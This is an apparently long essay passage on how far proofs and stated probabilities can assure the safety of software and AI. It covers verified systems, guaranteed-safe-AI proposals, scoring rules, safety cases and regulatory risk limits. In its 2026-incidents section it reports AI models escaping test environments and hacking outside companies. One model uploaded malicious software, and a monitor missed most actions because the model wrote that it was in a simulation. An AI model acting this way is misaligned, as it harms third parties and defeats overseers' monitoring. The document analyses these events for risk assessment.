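| Code connecting the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
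| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

In a study that took more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement, and found none. This is impressive because protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers note that even mature unverified systems have many protocol faults. The 16 faults they did find were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where the proved part meets everything else. They built a testing toolkit for those places that can detect 13 of the 16.

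One of the 11 faults in the table's first row involved code generated from the verified part of Verdi, whose proof did not cover memory use. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another crashed because it ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed.

IronFleet's missing requirement is an example of the specification gap. If a network delivers the same payment request twice, the customer should pay only once. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the protection off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. When they reported this, IronFleet's developers said they already knew, and that "linearizability", the property they aimed to prove, did not, as they understood it, include handling duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues thought most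 users would expect it to. So a customer who heard that IronFleet was "proved linearizable" could easily have believed that the proof covered duplicates, even though its developers did not believe this.

Three prototypes are a small sample. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) adds that the fair comparison is with systems that other people checked by other methods at the same cost. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison.

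The comparative evidence is better for compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 faults to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code.

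One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues found six faults in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Two more came from its model of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. But they found no faults in the middle stage, which makes the code more efficient, although they found faults in that stage of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) repeats this result on the blog of Richard Lipton, who had doubted such proofs 40 years earlier.

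The proofs therefore worked as intended, and the faults were mostly in the assumptions. This makes a list of assumptions very useful, and the seL4 team publishes one. The proof assumes that the hardware works as modelled, that about 340 lines of low-level code (on one type of processor) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly. For the part of the proof about how the kernel accesses its own memory, the team worked out by hand which conditions it needed to prove, and it tells readers "you have to trust us" that those conditions are complete.

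The seL4 team even lists an assumption it knows to be false. Its proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The model omits timing, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The team says so and limits its conclusion to the channels in the model. Readers can therefore distinguish what the team has proved from what it believes, which is hard to do with most published risk figures.

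### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release.

Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it does. Nobody has to understand the AI system's inner workings, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

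Even the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is difficult to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and their situation, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty. In a simple example, the AI system follows a plan with n steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the plan is safe according to the world model, then

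P(the plan meets the specification) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a 1,000-step plan has at least a 90% probability of being safe. For 10,000 steps, that lower bound drops to 37%. All the doubt in these figures comes from ε, which somebody has to estimate, and doubt about the specification is additional.

### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to avoid relying on a single world model. They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. If the AI system acts only when every member considers the risk acceptable, then the member with the true theory has agreed, so the risk really is acceptable. A majority vote wouldn't guarantee this, because that member could be outvoted.

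This would also give a veto to a member with an absurd theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by how plausible it is. A theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability as data come in. They use a result that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. It follows that

P(harm) ≤ max [posterior × P(harm according to the theory)] / (δ × prior of the true theory),

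where the maximum is over all the theories. The true theory is one of them, so its posterior times its probability of harm cannot exceed the maximum. Dividing by the lowest value that its posterior can have gives the limit.

The limit can be very loose. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. We then divide by 1/1,000 × 5%, which is 1/20,000. To guarantee that the risk is at most 1%, the product in the brackets can't exceed 1 in 2 million for any theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that the formula can give a limit above 100%.

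The tighter version gives a veto only to theories that are plausible enough. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior, so α must be below 1 in 20,000 in this example.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten levers. Pulling a lever gives a random reward, and a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the game. The player begins with 1,024 equally likely theories about which levers pay best, so a 95% guarantee again requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and the player often blew up. In between, it did about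 as well as averaging the theories' predictions. An α low enough for a 95% guarantee would probably have left the player doing very little.

The specification gap also appears in this approach. One theory might define harm as somebody getting hurt, and another as somebody recording that a person got hurt. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is right. An AI system that relied on the second theory could tamper with the records instead of preventing injuries. A sufficiently cautious committee includes both theories. If the true theory also counts tampering as harmful, the system can avoid tampering before any has occurred.

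Each of these guarantees depends on something that people have to believe without a proof:

| Guarantee | What people have to believe |
|---|---|
| The AI system always meets the specification | The world model covers every relevant effect of its actions |
| It meets the specification over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ | The chance that the world model is wrong at each step is at most ε |
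| With enough data, a cautious and plausible theory doesn't understate the risk | The true theory is on the list, and each observation is an independent sample from a world that doesn't change |
| With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the most worried plausible theory doesn't understate the risk | The true theory is on the list, and its prior is at least as large as people assumed when they set α |

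Developers also have to believe that the specification describes the harm they care about. For the committee, they have to trust the posteriors too, which a real system would estimate with an imperfect neural network. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and worry that the AI system proposing the actions could learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### The case against, and the reply

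The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, makes the main objection to guaranteed safe AI: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather people spent the time asking directly which dangers worry them and why those dangers might or might not arise.

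*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures the essay cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

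The essay also discusses a proposal for machines that make DNA and come with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Such a proof would require predicting what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to make sure that their machine matched the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

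A commenter on the essay objects that the actual proposal was only for machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That narrower specification is much easier to prove, but it leaves more to belief, because a buyer who wants protection from every dangerous pathogen has to believe that the list is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model, and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as their example does with ε. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, and the seL4 team's list shows how useful explicit assumptions can be. It is a good argument for writing world models, but it doesn't justify confidence in any particular one.

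Their other answer is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system needs only one harmful plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read or check. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors in areas such as memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

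### Where the research stands in 2026

The British research agency ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple led at first. Its aims were to show that frontier AI could be useful in areas such as critical infrastructure under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

In late 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency redirected the £18 million it had set aside for the training to tools for writing and checking proofs.

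In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, announced another change. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had provided good evidence for that choice. In it, verified software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

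ARIA still hopes to apply its work to power grids and medical devices, but it has started where proof already works best. It is much easier to specify what a firewall should block than what would count as harm from a general-purpose AI system. The more ambitious idea, AI systems that learn world models people can formally analyse, is still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents it as a vision, though it cites early results such as learned models with a measurable error.

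### When proofs become cheap

Meanwhile, proving things has become much easier. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude worked mostly on its own for 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

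No group of mathematicians is going to read and discuss 13 million lines, as De Millo and his co-authors wanted. People have to trust the proof checker, and checkers have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, which a later version fixed. Proofs accepted by a faulty checker may still be correct, and anyone can run them again on the corrected version. Thousands of people rely on the same checker, so the social process that the 1979 paper described can work on the checker, if not on each proof.

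Someone also has to check that the theorem's formal statement says what was intended. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a schoolchild can see that it says what Fermat meant. This is harder to check for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a mistake in one definition would change what a proof established. The claim "This AI system will cause no unacceptable harm" is harder still, and nobody has a formal version that most people would accept. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

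If a developer has an AI model write the specification as well, the model could write one that is easy to satisfy, on purpose or by accident. People make this mistake too. The other specification fault that Fonseca and colleagues found was in a small test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but it looked at the wrong item and so could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification doesn't cover whatever they broke. This used to be laborious, but with AI models writing the proofs, a developer could try it thousands of times. The method tests only protections the program already has, so it can't reveal one that the designers never thought of. To find out that the radar needs to ignore the moon, the developer still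 has to show the specification to someone who knows about radar.

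## Can anyone test whether a stated probability is accurate and sincere?

A stated probability is accurate if events match it, and sincere if it is the probability that the people stating it actually believe. NASA's managers may have sincerely believed that a Shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, but they were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. A company could also publish a figure that nobody there believes but that turns out to be right. Good tests of both accuracy and sincerity exist for everyday forecasts, but they require many outcomes.

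### Scoring a forecaster

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, her 30% forecasts are well calibrated. Nobody can directly observe whether she believed those forecasts, but a scoring rule can give her an incentive to say what she believes.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

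Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is b and says that it is q. The score she should expect is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

She can affect only the last term, which is zero when she says what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". If she believes 30% and says 10%, she expects to lose an extra 0.04 on each forecast, and the loss becomes obvious over a few hundred forecasts.

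### Why the scores fail for catastrophes

Suppose an engineer believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but states 0.01%. Her expected loss from misstating the risk is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, which is roughly 1/400 of the forecaster's. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no catastrophe, and the false figure gets a better score than the 1% she believes.

A regulator could increase the penalty by charging each company $10 billion times its Brier score. Understating the risk would then cost the engineer's company about $1 million on average. But if no catastrophe happens, an honest company pays $1 million and a dishonest one pays $100. After a catastrophe, both owe nearly $10 billion, and the dishonest one owes about $200 million more. If neither can pay more than $5 billion, both pay the same amount after a catastrophe, so the dishonest company never does worse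 than the honest one. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes a tiny stated probability much more heavily if the event happens, but that penalty also comes only after the catastrophe.

Accuracy is no easier to check. Suppose developers make 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe. This record is more likely if the chance per release is 1 in 10,000 than if it is 1 in 100, by a factor of

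(0.9999 / 0.99)³⁰⁰ ≈ 20.

That is good evidence against a risk of 1 in 100. But even 1,000 clean releases favour 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000 by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence at all. Each time the claimed risk falls tenfold, it takes about ten times as many releases to support the claim:

| Claimed risk per release | Alternative | Clean releases needed to favour the claim by 20 to 1 |
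|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 33,000 |

No developer will make 33,000 comparable releases, and the AI models it releases in three years will be quite different from today's. A single catastrophe would be much more informative, because it is 100 times as likely if the probability is 1 in 100 as it is if the probability is 1 in 10,000. But the stated probability was supposed to help prevent a catastrophe.

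### Forecasting smaller accidents

Nuclear engineers also had too few accidents to count, so they studied near misses. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka reviewed reports of smaller failures at American reactors in the 1970s and estimated how likely each was to have led to core damage. Adding these probabilities gave a rate of between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, more than 30 times the estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The industry thought the new figures were far too high, but the two sides could now argue about particular events.

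An AI developer could publish forecasts of such precursors. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that one of its AI models breaks into another company's systems, and a 1 in 100 chance that a break-in leads to a catastrophe. It therefore publishes a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000. If four break-ins then happen in one year, the break-in estimate is almost certainly wrong. If the developer now expects four a year and keeps its other estimate, the yearly risk becomes about 4%. To keep its published figure, it has to claim that only 1 in 40,000 break-ins leads to a catastrophe. Nobody can test that claim directly, but a reviewer can ask how the developer arrived at it.

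Scoring also works for these forecasts, because the events happen often enough. If a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 40 unwelcome events and 12 of them happen, that result is more than 400 times as likely under a true rate of 30% as under 10%. Such a record would be a good reason to distrust the developer's figure for catastrophes. A good record is less informative, because a developer that forecasts break-ins well may know little about how a break-in would grow into a disaster.

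### The incidents of summer 2026

AI developers went through an unplanned test of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several AI models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. In August it found a fourth, which its first search had missed.

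Anthropic had already stated its belief. It released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June with a *System Card* (2026) describing its tests of them. The detailed section rated the risk from misalignment "very low", but the summary rated it "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5 on 24 July, six days before Anthropic reported the incidents.

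None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they did not refute a low rating for catastrophic risk. Anthropic had written in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, so it knew about this kind of behaviour but not how far it could go. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 was supposed to find hidden text in a practice exercise. It uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

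Anthropic's August risk argument relies on monitoring to catch at least one of an AI model's attempts to do harm. But when Anthropic ran part of its monitoring system on the transcripts after the incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, but one of them probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had not noticed any of the incidents until OpenAI's troubles led it to look, and asks whether it would notice the next one.

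Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because someone had left an internet connection open by mistake and Claude had apparently attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. By September it thought Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding considerable evidence that the targets were real. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

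Anthropic's researchers tested the earlier explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it took everything for a simulation. They restarted it from points in the transcript and changed the evidence in front of it. If that explanation was right, stronger signs of reality should have made it stop, but they made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. People can test each other in the same way, by checking whether someone's actions change when that person sees evidence against the belief that supposedly explains them.

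The best evidence of what people at OpenAI believed before the Hugging Face breach is the on-call staff's decision that an evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they made this decision after a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Another team had seen the message board a month earlier, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about it.

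A hypothetical example shows how much incidents like these should change a belief about catastrophes. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 1 in 100. Its overall credence in a catastrophe is then about 1 in 1,700. Suppose break-ins have a 20% chance of happening if the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance if it is 1 in 100. If break-ins happen, the developer should raise its probability of the higher risk from 5% to 19%, and its overall credence to about 1 in 500.

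This result depends on the 20% and the 90%. A developer that didn't write these figures down beforehand can say afterwards that it expected some incidents whether the risk was high or low. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low", it moved in the right direction, but without figures nobody can tell whether it moved far enough.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on biological weapons. Over 11 months, 133 million exchanges between contractors and its AI models had taken place with its filters against bioweapons requests off. A company can find out whether a filter is on. If it published the assumptions behind its rating, an auditor could check many of them without waiting for an accident.

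After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it expected such events to become more common, according to SecurityBrief. Axios reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of AI models misbehaving. It is hard to say whether this confirms the forecast, because most of the cases are not known to have done real harm, some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and people had begun looking much harder for them. If OpenAI had given a 70% chance that another of its AI models would break into an outside company's systems by the end of the year, anyone could have scored the forecast in January.

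### What decisions reveal

A developer reveals something about its beliefs when it gives up money for safety. Suppose a month's delay costs $200 million and would halve the risk of a catastrophe, which the company counts as a loss of $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile only if half the risk, times $1 trillion, is at least $200 million, so a company that delays for this reason must put the risk at 0.04% or higher. But if a company counts the loss as only $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns, it will delay only if it puts the risk at 4% or higher. An outsider who sees only the decision can't work out how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is without also knowing how large a loss it counts.

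By late August, OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices. In late September, it told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards and alignment.

Delaying a major release and pausing training are expensive, so OpenAI probably believed it had a serious problem. But it had other reasons to be careful, since Axios had reported in August that Alabama's attorney general was investigating the break-in. The decisions also don't show how large OpenAI thought the danger was, because outsiders don't know what probability of harm it would accept before resuming.

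The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue may be a better guide to belief, because the on-call staff made it without an audience. They presumably thought the danger was small. But the decision is evidence about a few people on one shift, who may also have been busy.

Anthropic's decisions are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would keep its most capable model to itself but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be holding Model 2 back because it is too specialised to sell, because it is too dangerous, or because its release might help other developers move faster.

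Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, when it rated the risk from misalignment "very low". It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps suggest that Anthropic saw some risk, but the rating could still be sincere because it describes the risk that remains after such work.

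Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is more revealing. One version had extra alignment training, which taught it, for example, to accept that a task was impossible. The other version didn't have this training and did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A company that sincerely believed the risk was very low might well accept a small loss of alignment for a better product, so the decision supports the sincerity of the June rating but casts some doubt on its accuracy.

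Mowshowitz expects developers to act on their beliefs even when their beliefs conflict with their written rules. If an AI model crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed the threshold, he expects the company to behave as if it had.

### Does writing the case distort the belief?

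On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws that caused the fire.

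Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case rated fuel leaks "improbable", which was supposed to mean they would affect one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, but the Air Force's inquiry counted about 40 leaks a year.

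The belief that the Nimrod was safe seems to have been sincere, but 30 years of flying didn't justify it. With no other evidence, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini explain would still give about a 1 in 32 chance of a disaster in the next year after 30 years without one. Anyone who compared the word "improbable" in the safety case with the maintenance records could have seen, before any crash, that the safety case was wrong.

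Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

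An experiment on legal disputes suggests that the role someone is given can change what they sincerely believe. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents about a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both predicted how much a judge would award and earned a bonus if they were accurate. The motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when participants learned their roles before reading the documents, and about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards.

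The bonus gave these people a reason to be honest, and everyone saw the same evidence, so knowing their role early seems to have changed how they interpreted it. An engineer who has to write a safety case also knows which side she is on before she reads the test results. A scoring rule can't correct for this, because it only rewards her for stating what she has come to believe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies a related criticism from safety science to alignment research on safety cases. Much of that research treats a safety case as something developers write at the end of development to show that tests have found no serious problem. In aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one part of the argument. The paper warns that frontier AI could end up with "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm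 an earlier decision. It accepts that the researchers don't intend this and that their evaluation methods are rigorous.

The timing of a safety case affects what its writers believe as well as how the system is designed. A developer that writes its case in the last weeks before a release has already spent the money and announced the product, so everyone involved has a reason to find the evidence reassuring. If it starts the case before training, a worrying result can still change the design. But starting early doesn't solve the problem if the writers already believe the system is safe.

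### Making someone argue the other side

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good process makes authors look for reasons they might be wrong, for example by searching for defeaters. There is some evidence that this would help. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff repeated the motorcycle experiment but asked some people to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Most of the gap between the two sides' predictions disappeared. However, these people had only a few pages of evidence and no career at stake. The author of a safety case can also list only the defeaters she already knows how to answer.

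An independent challenger has less reason to go easy on the argument. QinetiQ had this role for the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read BAE Systems' reports or check the work properly before approving it. Readers therefore need to know what a challenger did as well as who it was. For their October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal risk report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so in August and thinks it should next time.

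After the incidents, Anthropic gave METR much better access. Under their agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The investigation initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. A challenger with this much access can compare what employees say privately with what the company publishes, which is about as close as anyone can get to testing sincerity directly.

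Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the AI system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally designed to replace safety cases. But the proposal the Ministry rejected seems to be Haddon-Cave's, which was to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on the dangers. Its rejection is a weak argument against having two teams argue opposite conclusions.

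A developer with two teams could also measure how much writing a case distorts engineers' beliefs. It could assign engineers to the teams at random and ask each of them privately for a probability of catastrophe before they start and again when they finish. If both teams started at 1 in 200, but the safety team finished at 1 in 5,000 and the risk team at 1 in 50, the final answers would reflect the assignment more than the AI system, and the developer shouldn't publish either one as its belief.

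### Who gains from a high or low figure?

Financial interests can bias a stated probability in either direction. A low figure helps a developer release its product, reassure its customers and argue against new rules. A high figure can make the technology look powerful and attract investors, or support a licensing system that only large companies can afford. The most profitable message is probably that today's products are safe while future AI will be enormously powerful and dangerous. Hubinger seems to believe roughly this, so a statement that serves a developer's financial interests can also be sincere.

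A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic had little to gain by disclosing publicly that it had chosen the less aligned version of Mythos 5. Raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low" is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the incidents were already public and keeping the old rating would have been embarrassing. A "low" rating just before a launch is weaker still. Both a developer that believed the rating and one willing to mislead people would publish it, so the rating alone barely helps outsiders tell them apart.

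## What does a stated probability entitle others to conclude?

If an AI developer releases a model and states, "We estimate the risk of catastrophe at below 0.1%," readers first need to know what period the figure covers and what counts as a catastrophe. If the figure is for one release, and the developer makes 12 similar releases a year, the total risk over five years could be close to 6%. If it covers everything the developer will ever release, the claim is far stronger. "Catastrophe" could mean 50 deaths or human extinction.

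Even then, people can read the sentence as a calculation, a belief or a commitment:

| Reading | What a reader may conclude | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | If the risk model is right, the chance of harm is below 0.1% | The scenarios, the source of each input, the steps it assumed to be independent, and anything it left out |
| Credence | Certain people think harm is that unlikely, after allowing for their own mistakes | Whose credence it is, how much doubt about the risk model it includes, and who disagrees |
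| Commitment | The company will make decisions as if the risk were below 0.1% | Which decisions depend on the figure, what happens if the estimate rises, and who can make exceptions |

A reader who thinks attackers are five times as likely to get past the safeguards as the developer estimates can rework the calculation by multiplying the result by five. Outsiders can't do this if the developer has redacted the inputs.

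A credence measures how confident the people who hold it are. Whether readers should share it depends on how much those people know and how good their judgement is.

A commitment doesn't require belief. A promise to keep risk below 0.1% is also weak if the company estimates the risk itself, because it can keep the promise by lowering the estimate instead of the risk.

### How regulators use limits

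Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published limits on tolerable risk after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A worker should face no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the work each year, and a member of the public no more than 1 in 10,000. The HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must still pay for any safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A figure under the upper limit is therefore not enough to show that a company has done its duty. The HSE also describes the limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense.

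Limits on each person's risk of death do little to restrict the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people in a country of 70 million and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening this year. Each person's chance of dying in it this year is about 1 in 1.4 million, which would count as broadly acceptable.

The HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE intended this limit for single industrial sites, so applying it to an AI model is only an illustration, but a 0.1% annual risk of such an accident would be five times the limit.

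The imaginary developer's risk model gives 1 in 10,000 a year, which is half the limit. Its engineers' overall credence of 1 in 200 is 25 times the limit. The release is tolerable on the first figure and intolerable on the second, although nothing about the AI model has changed. (Britain's nuclear regulator uses a stricter level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more, and neither figure would meet it.)

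The two figures also lead to different spending. Suppose the attack would kill 10,000 people, and a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and expects companies to spend up to 10 times the benefit. Halving a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year prevents half a death a year on average, so the developer should spend up to £10 million a year on it. Halving a risk of 1 in 200 prevents 25 deaths a year on average, which justifies up to £500 million a year. The regulator would therefore require a safeguard that halves the risk for £100 million a year only if it accepted the second figure.

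However, this safeguard has to halve the whole risk. If it only blocks the attack in the risk model, the engineers' figure will hardly change, and the developer should spend the money on something that helps with dangers it hasn't listed, such as a faster way to shut the system down.

### When does a statement of belief mislead?

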